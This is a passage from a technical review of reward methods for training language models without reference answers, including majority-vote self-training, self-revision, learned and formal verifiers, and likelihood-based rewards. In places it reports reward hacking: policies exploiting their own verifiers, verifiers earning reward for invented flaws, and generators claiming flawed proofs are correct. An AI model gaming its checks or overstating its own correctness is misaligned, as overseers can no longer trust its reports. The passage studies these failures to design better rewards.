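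A decisive experiment would train the same language model on its own votes in separate runs with 32, 512 and 16,384 problems, continuing each run until well after the model collapsed. Researchers would compare the runs after equal numbers of steps and after equal numbers of visits to each problem, because existing set-size experiments can't separate the effects of steps and visits. At regular intervals, they would score the same responses with votes and with true answers, and measure how far the errors on different questions shared a direction, for both the training problems and new ones.

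If Wilson and colleagues are right, shared errors should build up before accuracy falls. Ding's theory predicts that these errors will build up mainly in the large sets, while the model is still undecided on many questions, and that removing the shared part from each update will delay or prevent collapse. If accuracy falls while the errors remain unrelated, sharpening on individual questions would be the better explanation. A control run could train on true answers, with as many flipped at random as the vote gets wrong, to test whether the number of errors alone can cause the decline. The experiment should include both a Llama and a Qwen model, because Llama models collapsed sooner in He and colleagues' runs, and Wilson and colleagues did all their vote training on a single Qwen model.

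## Whether a model can check its own work

A majority vote can't detect an error that most samples share, but a model might catch it by rereading the solution. This helps only if the model is better at checking solutions than at producing them, which depends on the task.

### The generation-verification gap

Researchers call this difference in ability the generation-verification gap. *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines it as the rise in expected quality when a verifier's scores determine how much weight each response gets. Shafayat and colleagues use a simpler version for questions with one correct answer, y*. If the verifier f selects one of n responses to question x, the gap is positive when

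$$\Pr\big[f(x,y_1,\dots,y_n)=y^*\big]>\Pr\big[y=y^*\big]$$

If 40% of single responses are right and 55% of those selected by a verifier are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. This definition doesn't require the verifier to read the responses. Shafayat and colleagues used a majority vote as the verifier, so the positive gaps they found don't show that a model can recognise a mistake.

When a model does read the solutions, the result depends on how often it accepts right ones and how often it accepts wrong ones. If a is the share of solutions that are right, and the model accepts a share t of the right ones and a share w of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted solutions that are right is

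$$\frac{at}{at+(1-a)w}$$

Suppose 40% of a model's solutions are right, and when checking them it accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 75% of the accepted solutions are right. If it also accepts 90% of the wrong ones, the share stays at 40% and checking doesn't help. On questions so hard that only 5% of solutions are right, a model with the original acceptance rates would be right on just 19% of the solutions it accepts.

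In the puzzle game Countdown, checking an answer should be much easier than finding one. The player combines given numbers, using each once, to reach a target, such as 148 from 3, 5, 7 and 50. There are 7,680 ways to arrange four numbers, three operations and the brackets, although many are equivalent. Confirming that 3 × 50 − (7 − 5) is a solution takes only three short calculations.

It is less certain that a model can check a mathematical proof more easily than it can write one. A reader can follow an argument without inventing it, but one bad step invalidates the proof, and that step may look harmless, like dividing by x − y when x could equal y. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. In their view, such models lack this generation-verification gap for proofs in ordinary language.

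Suppose a model recommends that a city charge drivers to enter its centre. The model can check the revenue arithmetic and whether the plan mentions disabled drivers. But whether traffic would fall depends on how people would react, and checking a prediction about that takes much the same knowledge as making one. Whether less traffic would justify the cost to poorer commuters is partly a question of values. Shafayat and colleagues' definition can't be applied here because there is no reference answer, y*. The definition in *Mind the Gap* could be applied, but only after someone had decided how to measure the quality of a recommendation.

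### Critique and revision

The simplest way to use a model's checking ability is to have it criticise an answer and then rewrite it. *Self-Refine* (2023) does this with one model and no training. The model writes an answer, gives feedback on it, and then uses the feedback to write a new version, with a separate prompt for each step. It repeats the last two steps until it meets a stopping condition. The paper's examples include making a conversational reply more engaging and a program more efficient.

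On questions with right and wrong answers, revision has exactly two effects on accuracy. It corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones, and the net gain is the difference:

$$\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}=(1-a)\,c-a\,s$$

Suppose revision corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 5 percentage points, but a model that starts at 90% loses 7, because it has few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. To keep the same accuracy after revision, the model that starts at 90% has to correct a share of its wrong answers nine times as large as the share of right answers it spoils.

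Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. They also objected that the gains reported in earlier work often came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop, as Mirzaei (2026) summarises it in *Sample More, Reflect Less*. If a program stops the loop as soon as the answer is right, the model never changes a correct answer, so revision can't lower accuracy. Even a model that picked an untried option at random each time would get every four-option question right within three revisions.

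A model that knows its answer is wrong may still not criticize it usefully. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer, and had them write hints that didn't reveal the answer. The models then retried the questions with the hints. Overall accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4%. Retrying without hints would probably have corrected some answers too, so the hints may have contributed even less. Longer hints went with smaller gains, and many of them contained repetition or unrelated statements.

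### Where revision helps

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested revision without outside feedback on five models. One task was logical satisfiability (SAT), in which the model sets variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. As in Countdown, finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. The table compares SAT with the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. "Corrected" and "spoiled" are percentages of all questions.

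| Model | SAT accuracy | Corrected / spoiled | BBEH accuracy | Corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 32.5 / 2.1 | 27.75% → 26.50% | 8.50 / 9.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 17.9 / 0.0 | 35.00% → 34.50% | 12.75 / 13.25 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 14.5 / 0.4 | 39.00% → 42.75% | 7.00 / 3.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 22.6 / 0.4 | 42.00% → 47.75% | 15.50 / 9.75 |
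| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.0 / 0.0 | 84.00% → 85.07% | 4.00 / 2.93 |

On SAT, revision removed 46% to 100% of errors, depending on the model, and made almost no correct answers wrong. On the BBEH questions, Claude Haiku corrected nearly as many answers as it made wrong, so its accuracy changed little even though many answers changed. Revision worked better on BBEH questions without answer options, where DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 35.3% to 47.0%.

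The clearest sign of guessing comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Claude Haiku answered 11% of the multiple-choice questions correctly before revision and 13.5% after. It answered only 2.5% correctly both times, compared with about 1.5% expected if the two sets of answers were unrelated. Revision there seems to have been more like guessing again than checking the first answer.

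Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy it is to verify answers in each BBEH sub-task. These ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision, compared with 0.54 for ratings of how much reasoning a sub-task needs. One of their word games, Codenames, gives some idea of what can happen when no answer is strictly correct, though they didn't test long-form writing. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved.

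*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains on some reasoning tasks. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy by 6.7 points on MATH and by 22.1 points on GPQA's science questions. The GPQA baseline was only 18.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so some of that gain may come from fixing how the models gave their answers. On GSM8K, Self-Refine gained 5.3 points, but a single response with step-by-step reasoning gained 5.5. Reflexion, in which the model reflects on a failed attempt and tries again, lost 18.8 points on GSM8K when it had no external tools.

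### Revision against voting at equal cost

Revision, like debate, is fairly compared with a majority vote that uses as many tokens. Stav and colleagues did not make this comparison, although their procedure called the model two or three times per question. Mirzaei made it with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. For every method, Mirzaei counted all the tokens the model generated, including its criticism, and estimated the accuracy of a majority vote that used the same number.

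| Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 543 | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Self-Refine, three rounds | 2,627 | 66.7% | 73.0% |
| Forced Reflexion, three rounds | 3,206 | 63.3% | 73.5% |
| Model picks the best of eight | 4,335 | 71.3% | 73.7% |

Voting did significantly better than the other method in ten of the 36 comparisons across methods, models and benchmarks, after a correction for testing several methods on each benchmark. It did not do significantly worse in any of them. In five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as a single response, so its three rounds of criticism either changed no answers or spoiled as many as they corrected.

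Reflexion normally lets the model decide whether to try again. The 1.5-billion-parameter model never tried again because it judged all its answers correct, even though more than half of its MATH-500 answers were wrong. Mirzaei therefore added the forced version in the table, which always makes three further attempts.

Mirzaei tested checking more directly by having each model pick the best of eight responses and comparing its choice with the most common answer among the eight. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter model's choice was right 52.0% of the time, while the most common answer was right 69.3% of the time. At 7 billion parameters the figures were 71.3% and 72.7%, too close to tell apart with 150 questions. The smallest model picked the first response about three quarters of the time, so it was barely comparing them.

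These are small models from one family, and the questions have short answers that suit a vote. On SAT, several solutions may be correct, so correct answers could split the vote even though each would pass a check. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite of Mirzaei's result in tests on newer and mostly larger models (GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2). Responses that built on earlier attempts beat separate responses with the same amount of compute, without extra training. The two studies differ in their models and in how they combine the answers, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

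Training can also make revision worthwhile. *PAG* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to verify and revise its own answers. After this training, a vote over eight responses, each given one round of correction, beat a vote over uncorrected responses with four times the budget on MATH-500. But the training used reference answers, so the result doesn't show whether a model can learn to check its work without them.

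### Rewarding a model for passing its own check

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown puzzles without using true answers, then tested them on 1,000 others. The model wrote a solution, a second prompt had it judge whether the solution was correct, and its verdict served as the reward. For comparison, they trained with true rewards and with the average log-probability of the response, the confidence reward that had led to repetition in their earlier runs.

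Both models reached higher test accuracy with their own verdicts than with the log-probability reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy exploiting the verifier with wrong solutions that it accepted. The accuracy of the verdicts then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of correct solutions rose throughout. The rising share is better evidence than the accuracy of the verdicts, because a checker that accepts everything is right half the time if half of the solutions are right, even though its verdicts contain no information.

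The result depended on the prompt and on the model. He and colleagues tried two versions of the checking prompt, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of them. The instruction-tuned version of the model learned with both. It started above 60% accuracy, higher than the base model's final accuracy, and finished above 80%. A user without an answer key might struggle to tell which prompt had worked, because a prompt that makes the model accept every answer also produces a high reward.

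He and colleagues group this method with rewards from compilers and proof checkers, whose reliability doesn't change as the policy improves. But in the Countdown runs a language model did the checking, so its reliability could change. Countdown answers are also unusually easy to check compared with how hard they are to find. He and colleagues didn't compare the language model's verdicts with their more stable majority-vote reward, although a vote would need some way to group different expressions that are all correct.

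### Training a verifier for proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2 extends self-checking to proofs written in ordinary language, which no program can check. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, generated proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0.

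They then trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and give it a score. If the mathematicians' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

provided that its response has the required format. This reward has a loophole. When a proof deserves 0, a verifier can earn full marks by giving it 0 for an error that doesn't exist. To close the loophole, mathematicians also scored the verifier's criticisms, and Shao and colleagues used those scores to train a second checker, the meta-verifier. It judges whether the problems listed are real and whether they justify the score. Its rating, also between 0 and 1, multiplies the verifier's reward, so a correct score for an invented reason now earns little.

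With this addition, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the quality, so some of the rise could come from criticisms that it rates more highly but that are no better. Still, checking a criticism is easier than finding an error, because the criticism identifies where to look.

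The verifier then supplies the reward for training a proof generator. At first, the generator tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. Shao and colleagues therefore had it write a self-assessment after each proof and rewarded both parts:

$$R=0.76\,R_{\text{proof}}+0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof, R_score measures how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's, and R_meta is the rating of the written self-assessment. The table shows the total reward when R_meta is 1.

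| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a proof fails, the generator gets a higher reward for admitting it than for claiming success, but a correct proof always gets a higher reward than an admitted failure. However, the reward gives the generator no incentive to report finely graded confidence. If a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, the generator maximises its expected R_score by claiming a perfect score.

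As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier check every criticism. If enough valid criticisms supported the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no criticism survived, it got a score of 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. If one reading has a 20% chance of finding a particular error, sixteen independent readings have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. But more readings won't help if the verifier never recognises that kind of error.

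The trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. The model used a lot of computation. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. For every problem it fully solved, a proof passed all 64 checks. On the others, it usually found real flaws in its own proofs.

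Some of the other results rely on scores from the model's own verifier, namely the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 school-competition problems and the test showing that repeated revision improves proofs. A mistake that the generator and verifier both make would raise those scores.

The method needed human judgement, though not reference proofs. Mathematicians scored the first proofs and the first criticisms, and the labelling became fully automatic only in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but don't give a rate of agreement. Since the meta-verifier learned from expert scores, the automatic labels still depend on that early grading.

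### Training the solver and verifier together

CoVerRL tries to train a verifier with no human grading at all. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, take the verifier's first labels from a majority vote, then use the verifier to remove questions on which the vote looks wrong. One model plays both roles:

1. The model writes 32 responses to a question, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
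2. The model checks up to eight of the responses that gave this answer. If it accepts half or fewer, the question is dropped for that round.
3. To train the checking role, responses with the winning answer count as correct, and a response with the rarest answer counts as incorrect. The two kinds appear in equal numbers.
4. Where the model has judged a response wrong, it writes six revisions, which earn a reward if they match the pseudo-label.
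5. GRPO updates the model on all three tasks.

In the earlier group of eight samples (10, 10, 10, 12, 12, 7, 9 and 15, with 12 correct), the vote picks 10. If the model rejects two of the three responses ending in 10, the question has no effect on training. If it accepts two, it trains on the wrong label. The example labeled incorrect would then come from 7, 9 or 15, so the method at least doesn't teach the verifier that 12 is wrong.

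A verifier can learn to catch errors in the vote only if most votes are right and the signs of bad reasoning are similar across questions. It can then learn those signs on questions where the vote is right and apply them to questions where the vote is wrong. This seems to happen to some extent in Pan and colleagues' data. During training, the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-1.7B-Base caught rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it rejected only about 5% of right answers.

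The next table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA Diamond, after training on MATH. "After revision" means the model checked its first answer and rewrote it if the check failed.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote (TTRL) | CoVerRL, first answer | CoVerRL, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8% | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
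| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

Revision didn't help the models trained on votes alone, and it slightly lowered the average for two of them. CoVerRL's extra gain from revision therefore seems to come from better checking. But revising also uses extra tokens, and Pan and colleagues didn't compare it with a vote that used the same number of tokens.

The verifier's judgements reportedly became much more accurate, but their accuracy should be compared with what it would have scored by accepting or rejecting every answer. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 53.5% of MATH-500 problems and judged its solutions correctly 55.8% of the time, about what it would have scored by accepting everything. After training, it solved 69.0% and judged 81.2% correctly, well above the 69.0% it would have scored by accepting everything. On AIME 2024, however, it solved 9.8% and judged 48.9% correctly,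 while rejecting everything would have scored about 90%. If the verifier accepts half of the wrong answers and 95% of the right ones, only about one in six of the AIME answers it accepts will be correct.

Several parts of the method are necessary. When Pan and colleagues stopped training the verifier, first-answer accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 69.0% to 64.6%, below the 65.1% from voting alone, and revision stopped helping. When they had the verifier give its verdict without reasoning first, its responses soon shrank to just saying whether the answer was right, and it became less accurate. They also combined majority-vote labels with the training method from *PAG*, which doesn't balance correct and incorrect examples. The verifier learned to reject nearly every answer, and final-answer accuracy fell almost to zero. That version also used a different training algorithm, so the imbalance may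 not be the only cause.

Over two passes through MATH, CoVerRL kept its rewards more than 90% accurate, while the accuracy of rewards from plain majority voting fell from about 95% to 80%. Longer runs would be needed to show that CoVerRL prevents collapse instead of delaying it, because Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote training on the same problems didn't collapse until after the second pass.

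### What a formal proof checker adds

CoVerRL's verifier can share the solver's mistakes because they are the same model. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) replaces that verifier with Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step of a proof. The method still selects a proposed answer by majority vote. Other models then translate the question and the proposed answer into a formal statement and try to prove it. If Lean accepts the proof, the responses that gave this answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Only one answer per question needs a proof, which limits the computation required.

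A failed attempt doesn't mean that the answer is wrong, because the translation or the search for a proof may have failed. In that case JURY-RL sets the winning answer aside and compares the remaining responses with one another. Let α be the winning answer's share of the responses. For each remaining response, zᵢ is the share of the other remaining responses that agree with it, and z̄ is the average of these values. The rewards are

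$$r_i=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(z_i-\bar z)+0.01\,\alpha^2 & \text{for the remaining responses}\\[2pt]-0.01\,\alpha+0.01\,\alpha^2 & \text{for the winning answer}\end{cases}$$

In the example, 10 wins with three of the eight votes, so α is 0.375. Among the five remaining responses, each one ending in 12 agrees with one of the other four, so its z is 0.25. The responses ending in 7, 9 and 15 have z = 0, and the average over the five is 0.1. The rewards are therefore about 0.058 for 12, −0.036 for 7, 9 and 15, and −0.002 for 10. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are +1.59, −0.99 and −0.06 respectively. If the proof fails, training reinforces the second most common answer and leaves the winner almost unchanged. That is the right outcome here, but if the vote had been right and only the translation had failed, the same rule would have reinforced a wrong answer.

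Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Model | Majority vote | Model as judge | JURY-RL | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6% | 34.0% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9% | 30.9% | 31.9% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 41.6% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

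JURY-RL comes close to training with true answers, and the two tied overall for Qwen2.5-7B. Training with true answers did better on the five mathematics benchmarks, averaging 48.4% compared with 46.9% for JURY-RL. JURY-RL made up the difference on the other benchmarks, mostly in general knowledge, which has little to do with proofs.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the fallback rule matters less than the proofs. The model still averaged 43.2% with no reward when a proof failed. Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the winning answer even when its proof failed, and accuracy fell to 34.2%. They take this as evidence that reinforcing unproved answers is harmful. But under their formula, that version gives the winning answer a reward of 1 whether or not its proof succeeds, just as plain majority voting does, and plain voting scored 41.4%. Something other than the reward must therefore account for the seven-point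 gap, such as chance differences between runs or an unreported difference in the setup. Confirming differences of one or two points between methods in the same experiment would require repeated training runs.

Even with Lean, the reward isn't always correct. On the training questions, 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were right, compared with 75.9% of those accepted by a language model acting as judge. The system accepted 88.0% of right answers, and the judge accepted 96.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to the steps before the proof. For example, if a question asks for positive whole numbers and the translation leaves out "positive", Lean may correctly verify a proof about a different question. A formal checker can confirm that a proof establishes its statement, but a model still has to judge whether the statement matches the question. For the recommendation to charge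 drivers, no one could write a statement whose proof would establish whether the recommendation is right.

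## Using a reference answer that no rule can compare

Exact matching fails when the reference answer is an explanation, such as "The bridge failed because its bolts corroded", which can be correctly worded in many ways. Another model could compare the meanings, but it makes mistakes and has to run throughout training. A different approach instead keeps the policy's reasoning, discards its answer, and measures how probable the reference answer is after that reasoning.

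### Rewarding the probability of the reference

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, call their version of this idea VeriFree. Let x be the question, z the reasoning, y the model's answer and y* the reference. If the gold reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbb{1}(y=y^*)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbb{1}(y=y^*)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

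The indicator is zero for every answer except y*, so only one term of the sum remains. Rewarding the reasoning with π(y*|x,z) therefore gives the same expected reward as sampling an answer and checking it, if y* is the only string that counts as correct. Suppose the reference is "8/5", and after some reasoning the model would write "8/5" with probability 0.3 and "1.6" with probability 0.6. A checker that accepts both forms gives an expected reward of 0.9, but VeriFree gives 0.3.

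VeriFree also removes some randomness from training. Suppose half of a model's reasoning leads to the reference answer with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. Sampling and checking answers gives rewards of 1 and 0 equally often, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. VeriFree gives rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 equally often, with the same mean but a variance of only 0.09. The remaining 0.16 comes from sampling the answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that the training update's variance with sampled answers equals its variance under VeriFree plus the average variance from sampling the answer, so it is never lower than under VeriFree.

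The direction of the update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The first gradient reinforces reasoning that makes the reference likely, and the second trains the model to write the reference after that reasoning. Because the reference's probability multiplies both gradients, reasoning that concludes "7 apples" has little effect when the reference is 6. JEPO, an earlier method that uses the log of that probability as its reward, always gives the second gradient full weight. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this teaches a model to answer 6 after arguing for 7.

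They trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models with rewards from the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier model that *General-Reasoner* introduced. Each cell lists accuracy before training, after training with the verifier model, and after training with VeriFree.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | GPQA Diamond |
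|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.3 / 47.0 / 46.9% | 17.4 / 24.5 / 24.8% | 17.7 / 36.4 / 30.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.2 / 63.0 / 63.5% | 24.7 / 34.3 / 35.1% | 24.7 / 44.4 / 42.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 59.8 / 65.9 / 67.2% | 31.0 / 37.1 / 38.0% | 38.9 / 43.9 / 44.4% |

VeriFree did about as well as training with a verifier model, without having to run one. The gains over the base models are harder to interpret. The smallest model scored below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA Diamond before training, so some of its improvement probably came from learning to give its answer in the right form. All three tests are multiple-choice, so they don't show whether free-text answers improved.

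### Averaging over tokens

VeriFree multiplies the probabilities of the reference's tokens, so one unlikely token can ruin the score. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, give the example of two three-token references with probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference, while the averages are 0.537 and 0.550. RLPR uses the average:

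$$r=\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t}\pi\big(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t}\big)\qquad\qquad \hat r=\text{clip}(r-r',\,0,\,1)$$

Here r′ is the same average when the model sees the question but writes no reasoning. If the reference is "No", the model might give it a probability of 0.6 without reasoning, so reasoning that raises this to 0.7 gets a reward of only 0.1.

When the advantage is relative to a group, this correction affects training only by clipping negative values to 0. All the samples for one question share the same r′, so subtracting it leaves the differences between them unchanged. If r′ is 0.5 and four samples score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, their clipped rewards are 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, and training no longer distinguishes between the two samples that made the reference less likely. RLPR also drops questions on which the rewards barely vary.

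Yu and colleagues trained three models on about 77,000 non-mathematical questions filtered from the *General-Reasoner* data. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, four general and three mathematical.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B-it | 19.9% | 25.3% | 26.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.6% | 38.5% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9% | 52.6% | 53.6% |

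On Qwen2.5-7B, *General-Reasoner* with its verifier model averaged 52.0%, and VeriFree averaged 49.4% when Yu and colleagues reran it. Averaging the token probabilities mattered most. When they replaced the average with the likelihood of the whole reference, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. When they removed the correction for r′ instead, accuracy fell to 52.7%.

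They also tested the reward directly, on 50 general questions for which people had marked eight responses each. Gupta and Joshi put the chance that it ranks a right response above a wrong one at about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for the verifier model and 0.61 for a rule-based checker. Guessing would give 0.5. They warn that scores from different papers aren't comparable when the graders differ. For example, *General-Reasoner*'s 7-billion-parameter model scores 23.5% on the Minerva mathematics test in Zhou and colleagues' paper, which used a rule-based checker, and 51.7% in Yu and colleagues' paper, which used GPT-4.1. The two papers also sampled responses differently, but the grader probably accounts for most of the gap.

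### Short, long and wrong references

One of Zhou and colleagues' training questions is which objects' distances astronomers measure using the period-luminosity relation. The reference answer is "cepheid variable stars", and their model answered "Cepheid variables". An exact-match check would reject that answer, but reasoning that leads to Cepheids should still make the reference more probable than reasoning that leads to supernovae. For a short answer, the reward measures the probability of writing one particular correct phrase, which usually ranks better reasoning higher. Adding other correct forms of the answer to VeriFree's mathematics training helped only slightly.

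*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) allows for different wordings by measuring how likely the model is to give the reference after it has given its own answer. When the reference is 14, the answer 14 scores 0.752, 13 scores 0.313 and 94 scores almost zero. This partial credit for close answers may suit an explanation but is questionable for a count, where 13 is wrong.

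Long references are harder to use. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole paragraph has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion, and VeriFree's reward is close to zero. Averaging the token probabilities avoids this but makes the important words count for less. Suppose good reasoning raises the probability of "bolts" from 0.05 to 0.6 and of "corroded" from 0.3 to 0.5, and doesn't change the other words. The average rises by 0.107 in the seven-word explanation of the collapse, but by only 0.0075 in a 100-word paragraph where those are the only two words affected. Small differences in how well the phrasing fits could easily outweigh a rise of 0.0075.

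*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compares these rewards on short and long answers. On short mathematics answers, the rewards gave similar results. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 42.7% on MATH with exact-match rewards and 43.3% to 44.2% with four rewards based on the probability the model gives the reference answer. The next table shows results for the same model after training on written proofs. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the reference, so lower is better.

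| Training on proofs | Perplexity | Reasoning length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 |
| Probability, as in VeriFree | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average token probability | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 |
| Imitating the reference, no reasoning | 3.04 | 5 |

The model learned nothing from VeriFree's reward. The other two rewards worked only as well as plain imitation, and the model almost stopped reasoning. Rewarding longer reasoning kept the reasoning from shrinking but made the predictions worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that JEPO's developers eventually beat imitation on long answers, with about ten times as much training. On long answers the reward therefore mostly measures how predictable the reference's wording is. The evaluation has the same limit, because perplexity doesn't measure whether the model's own proofs are valid.

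Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* that as reasoning gets longer, the reference answer's probability often settles into a narrow range, so all the samples get nearly the same reward. GRPO then magnifies the remaining differences, so a group split evenly between rewards of 0.500 and 0.502 gets the same advantages as one split evenly between 0 and 1. A reward that accounts for this effect beat the best earlier method of its kind on six of seven benchmarks, by up to 4.0%.

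If the reference is wrong, the reward is higher for reasoning that makes the wrong answer more likely. Suppose the reference is 7 but the correct answer is 6. Sound reasoning might give 7 a probability of 0.02 and faulty reasoning 0.6, so training reinforces the faulty reasoning. The damage is greatest when the model is undecided. It is small when the model is confident of the right answer in every sample, because VeriFree's updates shrink as the reference's probability falls and RLPR drops questions whose samples get nearly equal rewards. Zhou and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter model to remove poor questions before training, but the reward itself can't be used to detect a bad reference.

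### Writing a reference from several samples

These rewards are no use when nobody has written a reference. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, have the model write one from its own samples:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a question.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the responses, but not the question, and combines them into one new response, the pseudo-reference.
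3. In mathematics, a response earns 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-reference and 0 otherwise. For health questions, the frozen model turns the pseudo-reference into at least five yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-4o checks each response against them. The reward is the share of criteria met.
4. GRPO updates the policy.

For a question about mild high blood pressure, the criteria might include suggesting changes in diet and exercise, recommending a visit to a doctor, and avoiding a definite diagnosis. A response that meets four of five criteria earns 0.8.

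Jayalath and colleagues tested the method on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria from physicians, and kept 500 for testing. On MATH-500 they trained on the test problems without their answers, as in TTRL. The "combined response" columns show results for the untrained model's pseudo-reference used directly as its answer, and the "trained" columns show results for a single response after training.

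| Model | HealthBench: before | Combined response | Trained | MATH-500: before | Combined response | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 70% | 74% | 78% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 78% | 81% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 42% | 52% | 56% |

The trained models match or beat the combined responses while generating one response instead of nine. But in another table in the paper, Qwen's combined responses score 0.44 on HealthBench and 86% on MATH-500, both higher than the trained model's scores, so the result for Qwen depends on which measurement is used. Training Llama on a majority vote gave 53% on MATH-500, within the margin of error of 56%.

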